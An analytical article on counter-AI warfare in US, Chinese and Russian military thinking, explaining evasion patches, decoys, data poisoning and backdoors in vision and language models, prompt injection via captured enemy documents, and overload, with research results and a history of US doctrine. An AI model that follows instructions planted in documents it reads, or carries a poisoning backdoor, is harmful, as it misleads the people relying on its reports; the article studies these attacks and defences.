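# Counter-AI warfare in US, Chinese and Russian military thinking

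## What is counter-AI warfare?

Counter-AI warfare is deliberate action to make an enemy's artificial intelligence (AI) fail, mislead its users or become unavailable. Armed forces now use AI to pick out vehicles in drone footage, rank targets for commanders and steer some weapons in the last stretch of their flight, and an opponent can attack each of these uses. Attacks range from simple ones, such as setting up a dummy gun, to laborious ones, such as corrupting the data from which a program learns. Military writers in the United States, China and Russia approach the subject from different traditions and do not all use the same name for it.

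A simple example is an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground of the People's Liberation Army (PLA, the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party), described in Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025). A Blue Force used AI-assisted targeting to find a Red Force's artillery and fired on it in waves, apparently with great success. When Blue's guns began to move, the exercise controllers called a halt and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its own fire units. Red's commander had filled the range with decoy guns and with devices that imitated the signatures of troops. Blue's sensors and software took them for real, and each time Blue fired at a decoy, it revealed the position of its guns to Red. This explanation comes from the winning commander, and it doesn't establish how much of the mistake was due to the software and how much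 to the people using it. The case still fits the definition, because Red set out to deceive Blue's machines and Blue's officers acted on the machines' errors.

### From sensor to commander

A military AI system is a chain of parts, most of which an enemy can attack. The first is a sensor, such as a camera, radar or radio receiver, that turns a piece of the world into numbers. An enemy can dazzle the sensor, send it false signals or alter the objects in front of it, all without access to anyone's network. Modern equipment gives an enemy many sensors to target. Shane Shaneman of Carnegie Mellon University told a conference that the engine of an F-16 fighter carries some 5,000 sensors, any of which could let in false data or malicious code, according to Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*.

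How the system interprets those numbers depends on how it was trained. Engineers collect examples, label them ("tank", "lorry", "empty road") and adjust a model, essentially a very large set of numerical weights, until its answers match the labels. Developers of drone software train their models on thousands of videos of successful strikes, according to *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Anyone who can add false examples to such a collection, or change the labels, can alter how the model behaves. An enemy can also exploit gaps in the collection, since examples from an earlier war may not resemble the present one.

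The finished weights are a file, which a spy can copy and search for weak points. The model runs either in a data centre, which needs a lot of electricity and cooling water, or on a small processor aboard a drone, where space, weight and power are limited. Satellites, undersea cables and radio relays carry images to the model and its answers to the user. An enemy can cut these links, sabotage the cooling, or tamper with chips before the supplier delivers them.

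Many military models are part of an AI decision-support system, software that sorts information, proposes targets or suggests courses of action to a human commander. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story built around technology already in use, an analyst has three minutes to check the evidence behind a suspect's risk score, skips part of it and confirms the score. An enemy can exploit such haste, and can also wear the staff out. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, points out that decoys produce false alarms which people must then check, until the defender may have to ignore the AI altogether. Camouflage instead makes the system miss real targets.

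Shaneman compared this arrangement to a tower of blocks that falls if anyone disturbs a single layer. *AI Warfare*, by Wang, Makanju and Shao, also describes damage at the lower layers spreading upward. The comparison probably overstates the fragility, because a system that checks a camera against a radar and a radio receiver can catch an error in one of them. Zhang and colleagues recommend this kind of cross-checking.

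Security researchers have names for most of these attacks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out a common vocabulary for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorting attacks, as the OECD summarises it, by what the attacker wants to damage and by how much access and knowledge the attacker has. The classes that matter most in war are these:

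- An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong answer. Shapira (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tests two versions against software that detects uncrewed boats: a printed patch whose pattern comes from calculation, and a physically disguised hull. An input that someone has altered by calculation in this way is an adversarial example.
- Data poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns. It can take place in peacetime, as the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* observes, long before anyone relies on the result.
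- A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger might be a mark painted on a vehicle.
- Model theft gives the attacker a copy on which to rehearse the other attacks.
- Overload floods the system with more signals, false targets or meaningless data than its processors or its staff can handle.
- Physical destruction removes the hardware. Wang and colleagues cite Iranian drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf in 2026.

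Models that read text are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will process. Soldiers call physically destroying a system a hard kill, and disabling it by deception, jamming or overload a soft kill. PLA writers sort the targets into data, algorithms and computing power.

### Neighbouring kinds of warfare

Counter-AI warfare is different from fighting with AI. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the Pentagon used a data-fusion program, the Maven Smart System, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons for them in the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. An Iranian attempt to falsify the imagery that went into Maven would have been counter-AI warfare, and it would not have required AI. The two overlap when one side uses its own models to search for weak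 points in the other's.

Counter-AI warfare is probably best defined by what the attacker means to disable. A missile aimed at the data centre behind an enemy's targeting software qualifies, but a shotgun blast at one quadcopter does not, because it destroys a vehicle, whatever software flies it. Mike Kramer, then a technology chief in the Pentagon's office for countering improvised threats, made a similar distinction in the Breaking Defense report: "We are attacking the autonomy, not just the platform." Kunertova takes a broader view and counts interceptors, nets and guns among the countermeasures to AI.

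Ordinary jamming drowns a radio link or a navigation signal in noise, and it works just as well on equipment that contains no AI. It is less effective against a drone that navigates by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images and recognises its target unaided. Because there is no link to cut, an attacker who wants a soft kill, which disables the drone without physically destroying it, has to attack its perception. Some jammers already use a long-established form of deception, sending a radar false echoes instead of noise. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) traces the defences against this technique from the early 2000s to radars that use AI. When a learned model sorts the echoes, sending false ones is both electronic warfare and counter-AI warfare.

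The hardest distinction to draw is between deceiving machines and deceiving people. Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, from December 2026, describes dummy launchers that Russian troops leave in plain view near better-hidden real equipment to fool human drone operators. When Russian crews laid tyres on the wings of parked bombers, they meant to confuse missile seekers that match a target against a stored image, a senior American military technologist said in TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. That was an attack on a machine's perception, although image matching does not require a model that learns. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a decoy fooled a person or a machine. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, draws on service in a Ukrainian command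 post to argue that armies should aim their deceptions at the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision. Maurin, who now runs a company that makes decoys, concedes that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result".

The term is also used inconsistently. Defense One uses "counter-AI warfare" for the PLA's programme of attacking enemy models, and an Australian essay in The Forge uses "counter-AI" in the same offensive sense. Slides from CSIAC (2022), a Pentagon information centre, use "counter-AI" for techniques that protect one's own models. Attack and defence require much the same knowledge. For example, Piner and Motes (2021) researched which kinds of camouflage defeat AI target recognition for someone who was trying to build a robust recognition system.

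### The precedent of radar chaff

Attacks on what a machine perceives are at least as old as radar. During the Second World War, the British intelligence scientist R. V. Jones wanted to fill German radar with ambiguous information, and the physicist Joan Curran worked out the best size and shape for strips of aluminium foil that would do it. The British called the strips "window" and the Americans called them "chaff". Each strip returned an echo, and thousands of them together swamped the German sets. The radars had not been broken into or damaged, and they measured the echoes correctly, but the echoes came from foil instead of aircraft. *US must develop countermeasures against Chinese AI*, an opinion piece in The Blaze by the information-warfare consultant Chuck de Caro, compares radar to AI because radar also extracted a pattern from a mass of data that an enemy could pollute.

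The comparison holds for evasion and overload but less well for the rest, because wartime radar had no training data to poison. Failures also look different to the user. A 1940s radar displayed echoes that people had to identify, and an operator facing a screen full of them knew that something was wrong. A classifier identifies objects itself, so a good decoy may produce a single clear, plausible label that is wrong.

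Zhang and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same contest, in which each side kept defeating the other's devices. They conclude that the advantage went to the side that was quicker to notice its device had been defeated, withdraw it and issue a new one. For AI, they estimate that writing a fix takes days to weeks and updating the software takes hours, but that the time needed to notice an attack is highly variable and depends partly on luck. Decoys descended from chaff are still in service. Newdick and Rogoway (2026) report in *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* that wreckage found in 2026 pointed to American use of the ADM-160, a small air-launched decoy, around Iran.

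### Is any of it new?

Counter-AI warfare may be a new label for an old concept, since foil was already used to confuse radar in the 1940s. Kunertova comes close to this view in a study published in March 2026, which the Atlantic Council carried out with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, its funder. Kunertova surveyed the open literature and interviewed experts, put the resulting assumptions to policy specialists and scholars at a closed, unclassified workshop in Washington, and then used the results to build scenarios of the future. Kunertova concludes that AI brings the military no vulnerabilities that are new in kind compared with existing cyber risks. The consequences can be greater, however, because an armed force that relies on AI to see and decide loses more when the AI fails.

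The experts judged four attacks most likely: blinding reconnaissance sensors, spreading misinformation that fits no pattern the algorithms can recognize, damaging undersea cables, and spying inside suppliers' laboratories. All but the misinformation attack would also have made sense against a Cold War headquarters. The experts ranked the human user as the most vulnerable element, followed by data and algorithms, and computing power as the least vulnerable. They also considered an AI-enabled drone attack on the Baltic region and concluded that the choice of target, the damage and the casualties would drive escalation, whether or not AI was involved.

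The study relied on the judgements of informed people and did not test attacks on any system. Its ranking of the human as weakest also partly reflects how the question was framed. Counting the user as part of the AI system brings in familiar problems such as phishing and social engineering, both on Kunertova's list, which affect any office with a computer. Deskilling, also on the list, is a better candidate for a problem specific to AI, since it comes from handing tasks to the machine.

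The opposing view is that learned models fail in ways older software does not. HSToday's *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations* describes AI systems as "uniquely vulnerable" at every stage from training to use. According to SecurityWeek, NIST warned when it released an earlier edition that no foolproof protection exists. Wang and colleagues argue that conventional cyber defences are inadequate against such threats, but leave experiments to later work.

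The better argument is that attacks on AI work differently from ordinary intrusions. An intruder into ordinary software usually exploits a programmer's mistake, such as a missing check, which another programmer can find and fix. A learned model has no faulty line to fix, because its behaviour is spread across weights that nobody wrote by hand. The input that fools a vision model arrives through the camera like any other image, so a firewall can't stop it. Such models can make mistakes that few people would. Researchers have made a plastic turtle that a vision program labelled a rifle, and AFCEA, an association for military communications, describes a classifier that labelled machine guns a helicopter.

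Such attacks also carry over from one model to another. Zhang and colleagues trained a small image classifier that was right 73 per cent of the time. An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier cut its accuracy to 8 per cent. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data, and had to develop the attack on a substitute model they had built, still cut it to 18 per cent. Exploits seldom transfer like this between ordinary programs written separately.

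That experiment used a toy set of pictures and fed the altered images straight into the computer. The same researchers found that calculated attacks are difficult to design and deliver in the field, and that simpler tricks often work better. They judged that attacks that hide objects pose less danger to the Pentagon than the academic literature implies, and noted that engineers can often update a model against a particular attack once they have spotted it.

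Kunertova seems right about most of what an enemy would actually do, and right that much of the defence is familiar security practice, applied with discipline. Evasion and poisoning are harder to fit into that account. Guarding the network does not stop a model from misreading an accurate photograph of an object disguised to fool it, and a model that has learned from bad data still runs as its designers intended.

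An AI system may also fail without giving any sign of trouble. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a test of an experimental American program for recognising missiles, which did well until the testers slightly changed the conditions. Its accuracy then fell to about 25 per cent without any enemy interference, though it appeared to be 90 per cent. Kunertova expects that as these systems grow more complex, their users will struggle in war to tell foreign interference from a breakdown.

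## How does an attack on military AI work?

Evasion, poisoning, prompt injection and overload require very different amounts of knowledge about the enemy's system. That knowledge is hard to get in war, and finding out whether an attack has worked is often even harder.

### Evasion

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Training adjusts a model's weights until its errors on known examples are small. Evasion reverses the calculation: the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image until the error is large. The standard formula is:

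maximise L(f(x + d), y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, d is the change the attacker makes to it, f is the trained model and y is the correct answer. L, the "loss", measures how wrong the model's answer is. ‖d‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. The attacker looks for the change, no larger than ε, that makes the model's answer most wrong.

Someone who has the model can calculate, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it slightly would increase the model's error. The fast method that Zhang and colleagues used in their RAND tests then shifts every pixel a little in the direction that increases the error. These small shifts add up, because even a picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values. *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks* (Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell, 2022) describes the best-known demonstration, in which researchers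 added faint colours to a photograph of a panda. People saw no difference, but the model labelled the animal a gibbon with high confidence.

The limit ε keeps the change too small for people to notice. Real attackers don't have to stay within this limit, as *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) notes, crediting earlier research. An army hiding a launcher from software may not care if the paint looks odd. But it can rarely alter the image's pixels directly, because that would require breaking into the enemy's network, so it usually has to change the scene in front of the camera. One way is to use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes but covers only a small area.

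### From the screen to the vehicle

A patch on a vehicle has to work in every picture the enemy might take, unlike a change calculated for one photograph. The attacker therefore looks for the single pattern that causes the highest average error over many images, with simulated changes of distance, angle and light.

This compromise weakens the attack considerably. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed decals for vehicle roofs and tested them in simulated aerial images. Printable patterns calculated separately for each of 24 images succeeded every time, while a single printable pattern meant for all vehicles and viewpoints succeeded in 42 per cent of the same images.

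Printing and distance also limit the attack. A printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen, and a roof has limited flat space. At the resolution that Shrestha and colleagues used, each pixel covered about 5.6 centimetres, so a decal two metres wide was only about 36 pixels across. Their design was 256 cells wide, so the camera blurred most of its detail. Against one model that outlines vehicles, the decal succeeded 69 per cent of the time from 19 to 30 metres up but less than 4 per cent of the time from 50 to 63 metres. It also stopped working when the camera viewed it from more than 60 degrees off the vertical. The time of day made less difference.

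They then printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them. None of the 21 attempts within the simulated range of heights succeeded. As they point out, this sample is too small to show that the simulation was wrong. Zero successes in 21 attempts is consistent with any success rate up to about 13 per cent, and the simulation had predicted 12 per cent.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that strips laid on the ground around a full-sized car worked best on screen, but a patch on the roof worked better outdoors. On screen, the strips reduced the detector's confidence by 86 per cent and the roof patch by 73 per cent. Outdoors, seen from about 40 metres up, the roof patch reduced confidence by 66 to 80 per cent, while the strips reduced it by 57 per cent in one trial and 25 per cent in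 another. Woo and Lee suggest that the roof patch did better because it moves with the car, whereas small errors of placement or a change of viewpoint spoil the effect of the strips. The outdoor figures measure confidence, so they don't show how often the detector would have missed the car.

### Attacking a model through a substitute

The attacker needs a model to run this calculation on, but the enemy will guard its targeting model closely. An attacker without access trains a substitute for the same task, designs the attack against the substitute, and hopes it also works on the real model.

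In the RAND test on a small classifier, Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker with full knowledge of the model cut its accuracy to 8 per cent. An attacker who had the design and the training data, but not the weights, cut it to 10 per cent, and one with only the design or only the data cut it to 15 or 16 per cent. An attacker who had to rely on a substitute model still cut it to 18 per cent, so total secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. However, the pictures in this test were very uniform, and the researchers suspect that this made the substitute unusually similar to the original.

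Other results suggest that attacks carry over much less reliably from one model to another. Shrestha and colleagues designed their decal against two models and also tried it on others. On the most susceptible model, it succeeded about 60 percentage points more often than a plain decal of the same size. On four programs that detect vehicles, the advantage was less than three points, even though one of the four was a model they had designed it against.

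To build a good substitute, the attacker needs to know what the enemy's model responds to. Starck and colleagues describe finding this out by sending out different types of vehicle and seeing which ones provoke a reaction, but this takes time and the attacker may lose vehicles. Capturing a drone with the model on board is quicker. A stolen model may also reveal its owner's secrets. In *The 3 major security threats to AI* (Strout, 2019), Jason Matheny, a former head of the American intelligence agencies' research office, warned that an adversary could work backwards from a model to the data used to train it. He advised protecting a trained model as strictly as the most secret data that went into it.

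### The RAND study and later work

By December 2022, thousands of academic papers had described attacks of this kind, but few had examined whether an army could use them. That month, Zhang and colleagues at RAND published a study of a hypothetical American force searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications while the enemy tried to hide it.

For the camera test, they drove a Jeep with and without printed patches around a desert property while a drone filmed it. They assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the three models involved. On screen, the patches reduced detection almost to zero. Outdoors, they confused the models only when the drone was below about 100 feet (30 metres), because from higher up the camera could not resolve the pattern. The team concluded that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft might take a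 patch the size of a football field. They added that even if a patch worked in 99 per cent of frames, the model would recognise the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds in video shot at 30 frames a second. That figure assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, but such frames look much alike, so the real gaps would probably be longer.

For radar, researchers simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that send a radar's signal straight back. Placing one on each vehicle lowered the detector's score from 57 to 32 out of 100. After they retrained the detector on images with reflectors, the score recovered to 56.

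The audio test compared a calculated attack with cruder ones that needed no knowledge of the model. The target was software that identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82 per cent of the time. Calculated noise too faint for people to notice lowered this to 70 per cent, plain static to 56 per cent, and recording fewer sound samples per second to 32 per cent. The comparison somewhat understates the calculated attack, which the team had designed to fool transcription software.

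Later work partly supports RAND's conclusion. Shrestha and colleagues also found that patches fail as height increases, and they had no success in the range they had simulated. Woo and Lee's results are more favourable to the attacker. A roof patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres lowered the detector's confidence from 40 metres up, even on moving cars, whereas RAND had judged patches impractical for mobile vehicles. RAND was considering an aircraft at 25,000 feet. A drone that picks out its target in the last seconds of flight comes much closer, and patches may be more useful against it.

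The study was also narrower than its title suggests, because it left out attacks through computer networks. These may be more practical for an attacker who can get into the network, as *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first protection against many, probably most, attacks on AI. The RAND team also left decoys for future work, so its finding that objects are hard to hide from AI does not apply to showing AI false ones.

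### A worked example with decoys

In an invented example, an army with 20 rocket launchers puts out 80 decoys. The enemy's classifier flags 90 per cent of the launchers and 50 per cent of the decoys. This gives 18 true alarms and 40 false ones, so about 31 per cent of the alarms are real.

The army then improves its decoys, so that the classifier flags 80 per cent of them. It still raises 18 true alarms, but now raises 64 false ones, and the share of alarms that are true falls to 22 per cent. An enemy who fires one missile at every alarm uses 82 missiles instead of 58 and hits no more launchers. The classifier still finds 90 per cent of the launchers, so a test that used only real launchers would show no decline.

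| Case | Decoys | Launchers flagged | Decoys flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original decoys | 80 | 18 | 40 | 31% |
| Better decoys | 80 | 18 | 64 | 22% |
| Perfect decoys | 80 | 18 | 72 | 20% |
| Twice as many original decoys | 160 | 18 | 80 | 18% |
| Original decoys, stricter classifier | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% |

If the classifier flagged decoys as often as launchers, 20 per cent of alarms would be real. Launchers also make up 20 per cent of the 100 objects, so an alarm would not help the enemy tell launchers from decoys. Improving the decoys further could not lower the share of real alarms, but adding more decoys could. In this example, doubling the number of decoys at their original quality lowers the share more than perfecting the existing ones.

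The enemy can respond by making the classifier stricter. Suppose it then flags 60 per cent of the launchers and 10 per cent of the decoys. Most alarms are now real, but eight launchers go undetected instead of two. Decoys can therefore help hide real equipment by making the enemy more cautious.

The example assumes that the enemy looks at each object once, with a single sensor. A second look or a different kind of sensor would expose some of the decoys. Even so, the army only needs to know roughly what a launcher looks like to the enemy's sensors, and it doesn't need access to the model.

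### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning interferes with training, in which the computer looks for the weights w that minimise the total error over all the examples:

minimise the sum of L(f_w(x), y) over every pair (x, y)

Each pair consists of an input x, such as a photograph, and its label y, and f_w is the model with weights w. The attacker supplies some of the pairs. If these are simply wrong, the whole model gets worse. According to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), a language model's error on clean text then increases roughly as a power law in the share of poisoned data, and the increase also depends on the model's size and how far its training has progressed. Ordinary tests can reveal such a decline.

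A backdoor is harder to notice. The attacker's training examples teach the model to answer correctly on ordinary inputs but to give the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a trigger. Tests without the trigger show nothing wrong. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) treats backdoors as the more realistic danger for armed forces, because testers would notice a model that always failed on one kind of vehicle.

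The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs depends heavily on the type of model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that, for language models, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data. The models tested had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish when its input contained the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

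Gibberish is a simple effect, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a more dangerous behaviour. The models first learned from poisoned text to run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. All later training, including training to operate a computer, used clean data. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file location, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the program at least once in 32 attempts for 93 per cent of the test requests, compared with 52 per cent for the middle-sized model and 13 per cent for the smallest. On ordinary requests, the poisoned models performed as well as clean ones.

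Those results required poisoning 0.1 per cent of the training text, or about 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 420,000 in the other experiment. But the trigger still worked occasionally on the largest model when only 0.0005 per cent was poisoned, or about 500,000 tokens. An attacker who can publish on the open web seems able to plant such quantities. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27 per cent of one widely used training dataset.

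Software that finds objects in images has proved harder to poison. Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO could poison a detector of military vehicles only by corrupting a substantial part of the data, which made them doubt that the attack was practical. *BadDet+* (2026) reports that poisoned data alone did not reliably make objects disappear from a detector's output, and that the attacker also had to control the training process. But *CIS-BA* (2025) describes a backdoor triggered by an everyday scene, a person holding an umbrella overhead, whose success levelled off once 0.9 per cent of the training images were poisoned. That result comes from one model and one test video, so it is weaker evidence than the failures across several designs. An enemy probably can't rely on poisoning a targeting model with a few photographs.

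An attacker can introduce bad data at several points. Liezenga and colleagues write that developers of military vision software often start from public image collections and ready-made models because building everything themselves is slow and sometimes impossible. They assume that nobody inspects such large collections image by image. Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing for the Lieber Institute, also lists commercial and foreign data, suppliers and research laboratories as entry points, and considers a compromised engineer the surest route. According to an essay in The Forge, poisoned sonar recordings could make friendly and hostile ships harder to tell apart.

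Attackers get another opening in wartime, because models need retraining on recent images as equipment and camouflage change. Many of these images show the attacker's own vehicles, which the attacker can repaint. Starck and colleagues imagine an army that paints a red star on every armoured vehicle it expects its rival to photograph. The rival's model learns to associate red stars with armoured vehicles. When war starts, the army removes the stars from its tanks, and it could paint stars on civilian vehicles so that the model mistakes those vehicles for targets.

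The plan needs no access to a computer, but it would be difficult to carry out. The army would have to keep up the pretence for as long as its rival was collecting images, and older photographs without stars would weaken the effect. Training a model on captured footage or public videos carries a similar risk, because the enemy may have staged or altered them.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one continuous text. It has no fully reliable way to tell the two apart, so it may follow a sentence planted in a document as if the user had written it.

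This is a problem for a military staff because much of what it would want a model to read comes from the enemy, such as intercepted messages, captured papers and social media posts. Suppose a captured supply report contains an instruction for any software that reads it to describe a certain brigade as out of fuel. An officer who reads only the model's summary would not see the instruction. If the model only writes summaries, it produces a false report, which a careful officer may check against other sources. A model that can also send messages, change files or run programs could cause damage directly.

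An injected phrase can also set off a backdoor. Hu and colleagues hid a rare string of characters in short texts, such as a chat message or part of a log, and attached these texts to harmless tasks. Clean models never ran the attacker's program, but the largest poisoned model ran it at least once in 32 attempts for about 10 per cent of the tasks. The string was a trigger that contained no instruction, so this figure does not measure how often ordinary prompt injection works.

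The attacker needs to know, or guess, that the staff uses a language model and which documents the model reads. They also need to get a document of their own among them, which may be as simple as leaving it where enemy troops will find it.

### Overload

An overloaded system must drop some of its work or fall behind. A small processor aboard a drone becomes overloaded much sooner than a data centre.

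Some stages of image recognition take the same time however crowded the picture is, but sorting and tracking possible targets takes longer when there are more of them. Suppose a drone's processor can check 200 possible targets a second. At 30 frames a second with five possible targets in each, it has 150 a second to check and keeps up. If decoys and clutter raise the number to 20 per frame, it has 600 a second to check and must either skip two frames in three or act on old information.

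An attacker can also build the overload into the model. *Event Burst Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor for software that works with a camera that records only changes in brightness. The attacker adds a trigger and labels for nonexistent objects to some of the training data, leaving the labels of real objects unchanged. The model learns to report many possible targets whenever the trigger appears, but is meant to work normally the rest of the time.

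An attacker without a backdoor can overload a system knowing little more than roughly what its sensors pick up and how much it can handle. The attacker can also overload the people who check the system's alarms. In the decoy example, if each alarm took an analyst ten minutes to check, the original decoys would create nearly ten hours of work and the better ones nearly fourteen.

### How could the attacker tell whether it worked?

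A researcher can compare the model's answer with the correct one. In war, the attacker usually sees only what the enemy does next.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Access needed | Possible sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated pattern | The enemy's model or a close substitute, and the likely range and angle of view | The surface of the attacker's own equipment | The enemy ignores the vehicle |
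| Decoys | What real equipment looks like to the enemy's sensors | None | The enemy fires at decoys |
| Data poisoning | Which data the enemy collects and when it retrains | A source of training data | The enemy makes more mistakes, perhaps years later |
| Backdoor | As for data poisoning, plus a trigger the sensors will pick up | Training data, and sometimes the training process | The enemy's behaviour changes when the trigger appears |
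| Prompt injection | Which documents the staff's model reads | A document that reaches the model | The enemy acts on the planted text |
| Overload | Roughly how much the system or its staff can handle | The reach of the enemy's sensors | The enemy reacts more slowly or less often |

Decoys give the clearest sign that an attack has worked, because a missile hitting a dummy launcher is easy to see. The army that built the decoy benefits whether it fooled software or a person. Zhang and colleagues point out that decoys also give the enemy examples for retraining its model.

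An attacker who is trying to hide something can't easily tell whether the attack has worked. An enemy who does not fire at a patched vehicle may have missed it, may be short of ammunition, or may be watching to see where it goes. The enemy can't easily notice an object that its model has failed to detect, so the attack may work for some time without either side knowing.

Another difficulty is that testing a backdoor may reveal it. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack can be used only once if the defender discovers it. An attacker therefore has reason to save a backdoor for an important moment, but by then the enemy may have retrained or replaced the model. Conti favours poisoning enemy models but concedes that it would not guarantee mistakes, claiming only that it "may statistically increase the likelihood of misidentification".

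An attacker could learn that a backdoor had worked if the compromised AI agent has an outside connection. In the attack that Hu and colleagues studied, the agent fetches a program from a server the attacker controls, so the attacker would see the request. A military network closed to the internet would block that request, so the agent would not get the program and the attacker would not get confirmation.

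## How do American military writers propose to attack enemy AI?

Most American proposals for attacking enemy AI come from individual officers, advisers and commentators. A Pentagon advisory panel called for preparations in 2016, but official bodies have published mainly on building and protecting military AI.

### From Cardon's question to the National Security Commission

On 7 February 2018, Lieutenant General Edward Cardon asked a conference on unmanned vehicles, "Do we need a counter-AI strategy?" Cardon was leading the task force that would set up the US Army's Futures Command. C4ISRNET's *Does the US Army need a strategy to counter AI?* reports that he was thinking mainly of attacks on the Army's own AI. He warned that an enemy would find some way to counter whatever the Army built, and he wanted engineers to plan for this from the start. One of his examples was the active protection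 system, which detects a munition approaching a combat vehicle and deflects it faster than a person could react. The crew has no time to check the system's decision, so they have to trust its software and data in advance.

A panel of outside experts had already raised the offensive side in the Defense Science Board's 2016 *Summer Study on Autonomy*, urging the Pentagon to prepare to counter enemy autonomy while speeding up its own. According to Inside Defense, a senior official ordered a full assessment from the board in May 2017. The publication reported a similar order in June 2018, four months after Cardon spoke.

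Nick Wager of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which deals mainly with weapons of mass destruction, sounded more confident at a special operations conference in February 2019. Breaking Defense quotes him as calling a machine "easier to defeat than a human". Wager expected rival armies to take more risks with AI and gain an early advantage, then struggle because they give little authority to sergeants and other junior leaders. The Americans would benefit only if their own junior leaders could exploit weaknesses in enemy AI on the spot, which is more realistic with decoys than with poisoned data.

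In October 2019, Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal answered a call for ideas from the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to advise on the subject. The defence website War on the Rocks published their paper, RAND's *Military Deception*. They predicted "fog of war machines", programs that plan deceptions automatically. They also expected armies to mix fake signals into their real radio traffic, so that an enemy would collect few clean examples for training its models. The fakes would have to resemble the real traffic closely, but the army's own units would still need a way to tell them apart.

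The Defense Science Board's *Counter Autonomy* (September 2020) defines counter-autonomy as the capabilities and methods that could make an autonomous system fail in its mission. These include poisoning data, confusing sensors and making human operators lose trust in the system. The definition is broader than counter-AI warfare because it also covers shooting down any drone.

The task force struggled to find American programmes for countering enemy autonomy. The main exception was defence against drones, which it thought too narrow. It recommended appointing a single senior official for counter-autonomy. This official would have the same authority as those in charge of American autonomous systems but would be separate from them, to keep the official's thinking independent. The task force also wanted a community of specialists like the one that works on both stealth and the detection of stealthy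 aircraft. It recommended that the armed forces create an opposing force to imitate enemy autonomy in exercises, and that their laboratories begin research on countering it. These recommendations concern organisation, and the published summary contains no method for attacking any particular system. The board only advises the Pentagon, so the recommendations are not policy.

The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) took a more defensive view in its 2021 final report. NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* lists attacks on AI among five AI-related threats to the United States. It recommends a national framework for protecting government AI and teams of testers who would try to break those systems. A footnote defines "Counter-AI" as the science of attacking each technological component of AI, but the paper does not recommend that the United States practise it. The main recommendations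 in NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* do not include attacks on enemy AI either. They concern the Pentagon's readiness to use AI by 2025, its networks and its work with allies.

### Making hidden sensors reveal themselves

The most developed American proposal uses decoys to locate the enemy. *Leveraging Multi-Domain Military Deception to Expose the Enemy in 2035* (Pikner, 2021) considers how the Army could fight a great power that uses long-range missiles and a hidden network of sensors to keep American forces out of a region. American troops who went looking for that network would expose themselves, so Pikner, an Army lieutenant colonel and strategist, proposes provoking the enemy into revealing it.

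In peacetime, special teams would record an American unit's full signature, including its radio signals, heat, soldiers' social media posts and contracts with local suppliers. In a crisis, deception units would reproduce this signature in places where there were no combat troops. The enemy's AI would combine the signals and propose a target. To confirm and strike it, the enemy would have to switch on radars, send out drones and move missile launchers out of hiding. American forces would watch for this activity and attack whatever appeared.

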